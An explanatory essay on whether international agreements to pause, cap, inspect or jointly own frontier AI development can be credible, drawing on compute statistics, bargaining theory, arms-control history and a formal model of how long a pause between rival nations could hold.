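# The credibility of shared control over frontier AI systems and computing power

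## What shared control means and when a promise is credible

Shared control over frontier AI is any arrangement in which two or more states or firms jointly limit, oversee or own frontier AI work, or can jointly stop it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. In the simplest case, two rival governments, A and B, promise each other that no company on their soil will start a large training run for a year. A's companies stop, but A's officials see in satellite images that the cooling plant at B's data centres is still running at full load. They can't tell from the images whether the data centres are running last year's model for customers, as B's government insists, or training the next one. B's officials have the same doubt about A's data centres.

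A commitment is credible when the other parties have reason to expect that its maker will keep it even when breaking it becomes tempting. A promise between two governments to share control can fail without malice on either side if each thinks that the other might be cheating and that falling behind would be harmful.

### What the two governments would be limiting

Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through a program that repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's output. Running the trained model to serve users is called inference. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it has the model without paying for the training, though running it for many users still takes a great many chips.

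Training runs are usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations they perform, counted in FLOP. The largest known run listed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, though undisclosed runs may well be larger. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second. At 40% of that peak, 100,000 H100s would need nearly five months to perform 5×10^26 FLOP. A million would need about two weeks, if engineers could make them work together equally well. A rival therefore has less time to discover a broken promise when the party breaking it holds more chips.

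Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is crude because it leaves out memory and the links between chips. These also affect how many AI agents the chips can run, which is why, by the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

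The same chips can do training and inference, so the images of B's cooling plant can't show which of the two B is doing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and development and serving its products. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A ban on only large training runs would therefore leave most of a developer's chips in lawful use, some of them for experiments that help researchers find better methods.

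### Four arrangements

Under a cap or pause, each party promises the others that it will not, for example, start a training run above a stated number of FLOP or build a new frontier model before a stated date. Governments make these promises, but companies do the training, so each government also has to make its own companies comply.

Under joint inspection, each party promises to tell the others what chips it has and what they are used for, and to admit inspectors or instruments to check. The parties can also agree to restrain what they do, but joint inspection doesn't require it. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, describes a version that works through the firms that rent out computing power. A developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the firm that owns the chips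 confirms the notification before granting access. The Board also raises the idea of neutral data centres, which the parties would build and guard together so that nobody has to trust a rival's facility.

Joint ownership goes further, because the parties pool money, chips and staff in one project, or in one stock of chips, and promise to keep contributing, to accept collective decisions and to let every member use the result. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose such a partnership for "bridge powers", mid-sized economies outside the United States and China. They argue that sharing the cost of training a model saves every member money, because that cost is the same however many people use the model, whereas the cost of running it grows with the number of users in each country. They project that a leading training run will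 cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025. A member can break these promises by leaving with a copy of the weights or, if the machines are on its territory, by locking the others out.

In a deal to share access or benefits, the party with the leading system makes most of the promises. It promises the others use of the system or part of the gains, and they may promise in return not to build a competitor. Abecassis and colleagues put little trust in such access when it depends on a foreign firm's goodwill, since the provider can restrict, degrade or end the service. The leader also has to keep its promise when it already has its lead and needs the others least, a problem studied at length in bargaining theory.

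Actual proposals combine these arrangements. A pause without inspection depends on trust, and the members of a joint project may want a cap to apply to everyone outside it.

### Why proposals centre on chips

Developers need data, talent and algorithms as well as compute, the computing power of chips and data centres. Proposals nevertheless concentrate on compute, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons. First, frontier developers cannot do without it. Second, large sites are physical, so they are easier to detect than software. Third, suppliers can withhold chips, whereas algorithms are easy to copy and share. Fourth, inspectors can count compute. Fifth, few companies have enough of it.

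The supply chain is narrower still. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory in those chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest features. An H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, and an AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts. At those figures, 100,000 chips would cost $3.4 billion and would draw 100 megawatts, or roughly 200 with cooling and other equipment. To hide a project of that size, a government would have to hide the purchase, the building and the power supply.

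The narrowness of the chip supply chain affects some countries more than others. US export controls forced Huawei to rely on a separate manufacturing chain, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the company's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. A regime built on control of the supply chain would therefore start with one side already controlling the other's supply, and Beijing could reasonably see it as another form of export control.

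Better algorithms limit what any control on chips can achieve. Suppose that researchers halve the compute needed for a given result each year. After three years, a cap fixed at 10^26 FLOP would permit a model that would have taken 8×10^26 FLOP at the start. This rate is hypothetical, but the effect is real. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Computation per dollar of hardware doubles only about every two and a half years, so most of that fall must come from software, smaller models that perform as well as large ones, and perhaps lower profit margins. A cap set in FLOP therefore needs to be lowered on a schedule to remain equally strict.

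Chinese developers are the usual example of building strong models with less computing power. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, reports in *China's AI runs on American chips* that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power. The article nonetheless concludes that chips matter, arguing that China could not keep up without American help. To the extent that Chinese firms also use smuggled chips or rent capacity abroad, the gap in chips overstates how efficient they are.

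### Who holds the world's compute

Who controls computing power depends on whether one looks at where the chips are located, who owns them or who uses them. An agreement has to deal with the hosts, the owners and the users.

Epoch AI estimated on 27 October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, including the chips China makes itself. A Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026. It also gives China 18% when chips are counted regardless of speed. Both figures deserve some caution because the report wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington. Proposals from 2025, including that of Abecassis and colleagues, tend to use the shares from the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which are 75% for the United States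 and 15% for China.

Ownership is more lopsided. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total, which implies a total near two million, or 10% of the roughly 20 million that manufacturers had sold worldwide. The excluded chips and capacity may explain much of the difference between 5% and 10%.

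Several companies that build frontier models do not own the computing power they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI estimates compute use at the end of 2025 as follows.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, median | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
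| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts the compute in operation worldwide at around 16 million, so well over half of it is outside the five. A pact among them would bind the firms that now lead but would not cover most of the machines on which a newcomer could train. Declarations would also go out of date quickly, since the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

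### Two games

Whether A and B can keep their pause depends first on what each wants. Game theorists describe the two main possibilities with small payoff tables. The numbers below are invented. Higher numbers are better for A, and B's payoffs mirror A's.

| What happens | A's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff in an assurance game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| A races, B holds back | 4 | 3 |
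| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| A holds back, B races | 1 | 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ only in the order of the top two payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gives A 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. In the assurance game, A prefers to hold back as long as B does, and races only for fear that B will.

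Whether that fear leads A to race depends on p, the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back brings A an average of 4p + 1(1 − p), and racing brings 3p + 2(1 − p), so A does better by holding back if p is above one half. If being left behind is a disaster for A, worth −5 instead of 1, p has to exceed seven eighths. With those stakes, two governments that both want a pause may fail to get one because each is only 80% sure that the other will hold back. Better information can solve this problem, but it cannot by itself solve a prisoner's dilemma, where racing brings each player one point more at every value of p.

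A penalty can help in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose B catches A cheating half the time and can then impose a loss of 3 points. Racing alone now brings A an average of 2.5 points, less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, so the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game.

The AI powers' beliefs about the technology determine which game they are in. A government that expects an uncontrolled system to harm its own citizens even if it wins the race has the payoffs of an assurance game. A government that expects lasting dominance at little risk has those of a prisoner's dilemma. The two sides may disagree about the technology, and neither can see the other's payoffs. 80,000 Hours reports that American opponents of a slowdown often argue that the United States cannot risk one because China will not slow down. Taken literally, this argument implies that the United States would slow down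 if China did, as in an assurance game. Some who use the argument would presumably race in either case.

### Five questions to ask of any promise

The payoffs, the chance of detection and the penalty lead to five questions that apply to each arrangement.

1. Does breaking the promise pay? A party gains little from cheating if a secret training run would yield a model only slightly better than the ones everybody has, and a great deal if a few months' lead would decide the contest.

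2. Would the others notice? Inspectors may do well with declared compute, the chips and data centres that a party has reported, and still miss the undeclared rest.

3. Would they notice in time? A breakout is the resumption of forbidden development, secret or open, to gain a lead before the others can answer. The response window is the time from its start until an answer would come too late. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead over China at six to nine months. If that is right, an inspectorate that needs a year to confirm a violation protects nobody.

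4. Would the others want to respond, and would they be able to? B may catch A and still do nothing, because sanctions would hurt B's own economy or because B's leaders would rather not admit that the agreement has failed. Ability is a separate matter. B can restart its own training only if it still has the chips and the staff, and it can cut off A's supply only if A depends on it.

5. What is each side left with if the deal ends? Exit terms, the rules on when limits relax, when a party may leave and what notice it must give, settle part of this. Hardware settles much of the rest. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A government that buys no new chips during a three-year pause will come out of it with machines near the end of their useful life at the frontier, and if its rival kept buying,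 it will have lost the race while both sides kept their word.

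## What bargaining theory says about promises between rivals

A pause can leave one government much stronger than the other even if neither cheats, and both know this before they sign. Bargaining theory, the part of game theory that studies how parties divide something they both want, explains why this knowledge can prevent a deal that both would prefer to a race.

### When power is about to shift

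The standard account comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when fighting is costly for both sides. Suppose A would win a fight with probability p, and fighting would cost A and B the equivalent of shares cA and cB of what they are fighting over. Any division that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB is better for both than fighting. If A has a 50% chance of winning and fighting would cost each side 10%, both should accept any division that gives A between 40% and 60%.

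Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach such a bargain. They may hide or exaggerate their strength to get better terms, or they may be unable to commit to the terms. A commitment problem can arise even when neither side has secrets or misunderstands the other.

This invented example applies his model to AI. A and B are equally strong and divide benefits worth 100 points a year: markets, technical standards, and influence over other countries. A's developers are a year away from a system that will raise A's chance of winning a confrontation from 50% to 80%. Each side loses 100 points in a confrontation, and the winner gets all the benefits for good. A point next year is worth 0.9 points today, so the whole stream of benefits is worth 1,000 points.

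If A and B split the benefits evenly forever, each gets 500 points. A confrontation this year is worth 400 to each, which is half of 1,000 less the losses from confrontation, so both prefer the split. But next year a confrontation will be worth only 100 to B, the same as getting 10 points a year. A can then keep 90 points a year, and B will accept the other 10. To persuade B to wait, the most A can offer now is all 100 of this year's points.

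| Course | Value to B today |
| --- | --- |
| Even split every year | 500 |
| Confrontation this year | 400 |
| All the benefits this year, then A's terms | 190 |

B therefore forces a confrontation, although both would be better off with the even split. In this example, B would wait only if a confrontation took more than 400 points from it.

Fearon's general condition for an attack by the declining side is δp₂ − p₁ > cB(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning before and after the shift, δ is the value today of a point received next year, and cB is the declining side's cost in units of one year's benefits. The formula applies as long as the rising side's later demand leaves the declining side something. In the example, the left side of the inequality is 0.22 and the right side is 0.01, so the condition is met.

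B fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, not an attack by A, and inspection does nothing about that. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said he didn't know whether the United States would consider a pause, because China might not pause too. Inspectors could in principle settle Vance's doubt, but in the example B would still face A's demands next year even if they counted every chip A owns.

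Promises between rivals are harder to keep when striking first brings a large advantage. Fearon compares this case to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings usually help people keep promises because a cheat loses later business, but they don't help here because the victim is dead and can't retaliate. No peaceful division holds if one side's chance of winning when it strikes first exceeds its chance when it strikes second by more than the combined costs of fighting. A secret AI breakout would fit this case only if it brought a permanent or nearly permanent lead.

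*Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the theory to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence. Fearon is more cautious about how much the logic explains by itself. He thinks German leaders' fear of Russia's growing army made them readier to risk war in 1914, but he doubts that it produced the war alone. The AI example also assumes that both governments know a year ahead what A's system will do. If B's officials think the system may disappoint, they have more reason to wait.

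The rising side can make its promises credible by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon points to the old European practice of compensation, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. But handing over a source of power can also shift the balance. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there, and the refusal led to a war that neither side wanted. Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism underlies such disputes, first-strike problems and preventive wars.

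Fearon adds in a footnote that transfers cause this problem only if even the smallest possible one changes the balance of power abruptly. Chips look manageable by that test, since a government can hand over or switch off a few thousand at a time. Model weights look much harder to transfer gradually, because half the file is of little use and the complete file gives the recipient the whole model.

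### Making a promise believable

The economist Thomas Schelling described several ways around the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The most drastic is to give up the ability to back down. A general who burns the bridge behind his army cannot retreat, so the enemy believes that he will fight. Schelling's example for promises is a kidnapper who wants to release his victim but fears that the victim will identify him. The victim can make his promise of silence believable by giving the kidnapper evidence of a misdeed of his own, which the kidnapper can use if the victim talks.

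Hand-tying applies fairly well to chips. A could put its new chips in a country that neither side controls. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour fitting each AI chip with a secure processor that would block forbidden computations and accept new rules only if an agreed number of parties consented. If the device resisted tampering, A could not secretly go back on its promise. Nothing similar exists for knowledge. A can delete a file of weights in front of B's inspectors, but it can't prove that no copy exists, and its researchers will remember how they trained the model.

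Threats can also help. In Fearon's model, B would not need to fight this year if it could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms. But B will be weaker by then, so A has little reason to believe the threat unless B has made its response more or less automatic.

Schelling's second method is to stake one's reputation. A leader who makes a promise in public, or ties it to many other promises, loses more by breaking it. This should work for ordinary AI agreements, since the same governments also need trading partners, lenders and allies. It works less well as the gain from breaking the agreement grows, because a government that expects a breakout to make it dominant for decades won't worry much about its reputation.

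The third method is to divide a large promise into small steps. Schelling imagines two parties who each agree to give a large sum to charity if the other does. Neither wants to pay first, but if they pay in small instalments, each risks only one instalment to test the other. In AI, A and B might open one data centre at a time to inspectors, or lower a cap by 10% every three months. Each step has to be worth less than the cooperation still to come, so the series should have no known last step.

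That requires both sides to know how much each step is worth. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that there is no mature science of predicting improvements in AI, and that new abilities can appear with little warning. A government might hold back on nineteen steps and then find that the twentieth was the one that mattered. Small steps therefore suit inspections and chip transfers better than permission for ever larger training runs.

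Both greedy and honest bargainers can use all these devices. Rivals share the gains from a deal, but each wants the best terms for itself, a tension that Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces to Schelling. If both leaders publicly vow never to admit foreign inspectors, both have committed themselves to refusing and they reach no deal.

### The price of being inspected

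Rivals seldom let each other inspect their arms, although doing so would reduce hidden information and looks easier than solving the problem of shifting power. Coe and Vaynman (2019) found in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the openness needed to reassure one state can endanger the other.

In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches. Each period of secret work costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it hasn't succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability τ. S is what the deal saves the two sides together, and G is what the arming state gains by succeeding rather than being punished. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the deal can deter cheating only if

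[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the most that a cheat can lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the average gain from cheating. Suppose, with invented values, that S is 100, G is 500 and k is 5. If secret work has a 10% chance of success per period, the watching state must detect it at least 39% of the time. If the chance of success is 20%, the required detection rate is 94%. The required rate therefore rises steeply as cheating gets faster, which is a problem for agreements on AI if a secret run can finish in weeks.

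Besides this minimum amount of openness, there is also a maximum. The more the watching state learns about its rival, the better it would do by attacking or starting to arm, and at some point it would rather use what it knows than keep the deal. **A deal that depends on inspection is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.** If satellites and spies alone provide the minimum, the parties don't need inspectors.

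Coe and Vaynman show that without a ceiling, some deal always exists, however tempting it is to cheat and however slow the response. With perfect monitoring, a violation returns both sides to where they would have been without a deal. That result may be too optimistic for an AI pause, because a government whose laboratories have lost their staff during the pause is less able to respond than if it had never signed.

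Iraq after 1991 is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case of a state that could not safely accept enough inspection to prove it had disarmed. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the palaces large enough to hide weapons were where he lived. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his refusals as a sign of guilt, but on Coe and Vaynman's reading, he would have had reason to refuse whether or not he had weapons.

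B's data centre can be put to the same test.

| What inspectors see | What they learn | What else it exposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buildings, power and cooling from outside | A large site is running | Little that satellites don't show |
| The chips inside | How much compute the site holds | Layout and weak points for sabotage |
| Code and logs of running jobs | Whether a job is training or inference | Research methods, customers' data, government work |
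| The weights | What the model can do | The whole model, if someone copies the file |

A nuclear inspector can tell civilian from weapons uranium by its enrichment, but computations leave no physical traces, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note. To enforce a ban on large training runs, inspectors would probably need something like the access in the third row, which is the first to expose secrets. The access in the last row would let an inspector steal what they are inspecting, a risk that missile inspection doesn't carry. States would allow even less access to a data centre that also runs military or intelligence work.

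Negotiators can lower the floor by choosing what to limit. Coe and Vaynman expect a ban on producing nuclear material to be easier to inspect than a ban on turning it into weapons, because the first involves a few large plants and the second could involve many military bases. In AI, a freeze on new chips or data centres would need only the first two rows of the table, but it would also stop a great deal of harmless use. Coe and Vaynman describe the same problem with land armies between the world wars, when a ban on all motor vehicles would have been easy to check but ruinous for civilian life. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) treats this as a general dilemma, since almost all technology has both civilian and military uses.

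The other approach is to let inspectors learn more without endangering their hosts. During the talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, American negotiators gave up their demand to inspect anything at any time. They proposed a sensor at one Soviet factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type and reveal nothing about the design of the others. Engineers are now trying to build similar yes-or-no checks for computing. A neutral inspectorate could serve the same purpose if both sides trusted it, but the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq gives any inspected government a reason for doubt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI pause in which monitoring costs money but exposes no secrets, so its results don't account for the danger that inspections pose to the inspected side.

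Some sceptics think there is a more basic problem than monitoring. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve, and that such opposed aims make meaningful arms control impossible. In Coe and Vaynman's model, however, rivals already have opposed interests and still gain by avoiding the cost of an arms race. Trachtenberg's objection has more force if one side values the race itself because it expects to win or to exhaust the other, a motive that no inspection scheme changes.

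### What a record of kept treaties proves

Despite this gloomy theory, states seem to keep most of their treaties. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) offer reasons to expect this. Officials follow the established rule instead of constantly reconsidering whether compliance serves their state's interests, and it is hard to persuade them to violate it outright. States also help write the treaties they sign, and they may discover new interests while negotiating. Chayes and Chayes think that many violations are not deliberate, and that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance. Critics call those who share this view the managerial school. Its members blame violations on vague wording, weak administrations and unforeseen change, and they prefer help and openness to punishment.

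Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, reply that states' record of complying with treaties is misleading, because governments avoid treaties they expect to break. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by three quarters. At concerts, she hears its orchestras make about as few mistakes as those in a rival district that has kept up its support for music. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

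To correct for this, Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Deeper treaties need stronger punishment because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty.

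The historical examples that Downs and colleagues use give their argument mixed support. The first Soviet-American agreement on strategic missiles froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was building none, so it gave up little by complying. In world trade, governments strengthened enforcement as the rules became more demanding. But Downs and colleagues admit that the missile treaties at the end of the Cold War required deep cuts and had little enforcement. They suspect that the Soviet collapse partly explains this, since the cuts look deep only compared with the plans of a state that no longer existed.

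Chayes and Chayes had already conceded part of the point. They call the general tendency to comply an assumption that nobody can verify. They also mention that members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, which were so high that the whale population crashed.

An AI treaty could produce the same kind of success. Developers would comply perfectly with a cap of 10^27 FLOP per training run, about twice the largest known run, for as long as none of them wanted to exceed it. The gap between the cap and what developers had planned to do is a better measure of the treaty's effect. The managerial view seems right for duties such as reporting chips or giving notice of a large run, where most failures will come from lateness or carelessness and help is more useful than sanctions. It is a poor guide to a long pause, where a single deliberate violation might decide which rival wins.

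### Governments that leave office and firms that never signed

The models above treat a state as a single player with fixed aims, but elections and coups can change those aims. Coe and Vaynman note that political change in Germany and Japan led both to abandon the naval treaties of the interwar years, and the United States left the Iran nuclear deal after a change of president. If each election had a 30% chance of producing a government that leaves an AI agreement, the agreement would have a 49% chance of surviving two elections.

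A partner that makes this calculation will want its benefits early and will avoid concessions that it can't reverse. It will also look at how the promise was made. American presidents conclude most international agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote that a formal treaty needs, usually with authorisation from Congress and sometimes on their own authority. Agreements that rest on one president's authority alone are the easiest for the next president to drop. Chayes and Chayes give some reason for hope, because major American negotiations involve many agencies, Congress and outside groups, and some of these will still want the agreement after the president has gone. Governments that never face an election are not obviously safer partners, because their leaders can reverse a policy without asking anyone.

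Another difficulty is that the firms that train the models are not parties to the treaty. A's government may be sincere and still fail to notice that a developer has split a forbidden run between several data centres, or rented chips in a country outside the treaty. B's government can see that someone in A broke the limit, but not whether A's government allowed it. If B retaliates against an honest failure, it may destroy a useful agreement, but if it always accepts the excuse, A's officials will learn to ignore violations.

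The treaty can reduce this problem by making each government responsible for every large run conducted on its soil or by its companies abroad, whoever ordered it. B then doesn't have to guess at motives, and A's officials have a reason to find the run before B does.

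## What formal models and simulation games show about an AI pause

Bargaining theory explains why a pause between rivals may break down, but not how long it might last. In November 2026, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model that calculates the duration. In his main example, two countries can sustain a pause for 18.9 months, after which the burden of monitoring each other outweighs the pause's benefits. Most of his inputs are guesses, so the figure is not a forecast, but the model shows what would shorten or lengthen a pause.

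### How a follower catches up

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind it. The leader has just built an AI that automates machine learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes these figures from the AI Futures Project. One of the agreements he wants to test is Plan A, the five-year pause that the project proposed.

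If the leader stops, the follower can still advance through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already worked out. In the simplest version of the model, own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains, so it slows down as the follower gets close. If a is the monthly progress from own research, δ the share that diffusion closes and G the gap, the catch-up time in months is

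ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ.

Suppose the gap is 100 units, and each month the follower closes 3.4 units through its own research and 13% of the remaining gap through diffusion. At first it gains about 16 units a month, which would close the gap in six months. But diffusion slows as the gap shrinks, adding only 1.3 units a month once the gap is down to 10 units, so catching up takes about 12 months.

In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as AI improves, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share. The 81% is the value that makes a six-month lag consistent with a 12-month catch-up time, another AI Futures Project figure.

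A leader could therefore pause alone for a year before losing its lead. In Gan's scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for a year and continues its safety research, and 27% if both pause for a year. An agreement matters mainly for pauses longer than a year, since a joint pause of two years lowers the risk to 7%. But this result assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme. If it can't, the risk after a two-year pause is still 79%.

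### What deterrence costs

In Gan's model, each government chooses at each review of the agreement whether to keep pausing or advance in secret. Survival is worth 1 point and strategic control is worth 4. The two countries split the 4 points evenly unless one breaks out of the pause and the other never responds. Active development subtracts 0.8 points and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
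| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A country breaks out and gets no answer | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country waits while its rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. With monitoring, A may discover B's breakout in time and restart its own programme. Both then get 1.0 points, as in an open race. B has reason to expect A to restart, because waiting would leave A with only 0.6.

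Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of times a month that it would expose a continuing violation. If the response window is w months long, the chance that a breakout escapes notice throughout is e^(−mw). A cheat can count on 1.0 points and gains another 2.2 if it escapes, so cheating is worth on average

1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw).

Complying is worth 2.5. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as 2.2 × e^(−mw) is no more than 1.5, which means that

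m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ÷ w ≈ 0.383 ÷ w.

With a 12-month window, the two countries need monitoring that produces 0.0319 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. This gives only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time, but that is enough to deter cheating because a country that cheats gains 0.7 points over complying if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails.

A low detection rate can deter a government that reasons as Gan assumes, but it gives little protection against one that doesn't. If B's leaders attempt a breakout because they value dominance more highly or misjudge the odds, they succeed 68% of the time, so A's government may well want better protection.

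Each unit of monitoring, m, lowers a country's payoff by 27 points. A pause is worth only 1.5 points more to each country than a race, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. Even at that level, the two would catch only 49% of breakouts that began on the first day of the pause. Holding a breakout's chance of success to 10% would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either would accept.

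### Why time runs against the deal

The minimum monitoring needed for deterrence equals the maximum the countries will buy when the response window is 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, the countries will not buy enough monitoring for deterrence.

The follower's catch-up time determines this window, and that time shrinks even if both sides comply. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, with or without a pause, and that research speed grows with the square root of compute. A follower that starts cheating after a year has the same models as at the start, but it can do research twice as fast. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two, and it passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. At month 18, a country still gets 1.044 points from the pause after the deduction for monitoring, slightly more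 than the 1.0 it would get from racing. At month 24, it would get 0.699.

A detection standard fixed at signing will therefore become too slow. Inspectors who can expose a violation within ten months are fast enough at first, but if the follower breaks out at month 12, it will overtake the leader before the inspectors report it.

Gan varies the example to see what moves the end date.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
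| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause never starts |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

At half the monitoring cost, the pause can last almost to its scheduled end. Gan's pause is 36 months long, and after month 31.8 a cheat could no longer catch up before the leader was due to restart. Equal safety research makes the joint pause safer by cutting the 10% risk in the first row of the payoff table to 6.8%. This raises the payoff from cooperation to 2.6 and shortens the window that the deal needs to 5.44 months. The extra time disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

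In the model, the window shrinks only because compute keeps growing. If the two countries also froze their stock of chips, the window would stay at 12 months.

The date also depends on how far apart the rivals are. The follower in the main example does its own research at the speed the leader could reach with 1.7% of its compute. 80,000 Hours estimates that China has roughly a sixteenth (about 6%) of the United States' computing power, which would give it a quarter of the research speed under Gan's square-root rule. In the most similar case Gan calculates, a follower with 27% of the leader's research speed catches up in 9.1 months, and the pause can last only until month 8.0. The comparison is rough because national totals include chips that serve customers, but it suggests that 18.9 months is too long for the United States and China.

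The pause may not start at all if the two sides are more evenly matched. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. An agreement with such a follower is impossible at Gan's basic monitoring cost but becomes possible at half that cost. If the two sides are also equal in capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating side ahead. The pause then cannot start if a six-month lead is enough to decide the contest, but it can last until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead is needed.

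### How much rests on the assumed payoffs

Gan states that no evidence guides his values for survival and control. His figures for the risk of catastrophe matter just as much, and they are milder than those in his own scenario. In that scenario, a race carries a risk of 80% and a completed 36-month pause carries a risk of 2.3%. At those risks, a country that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and the deal can then hold only until month 10.4.

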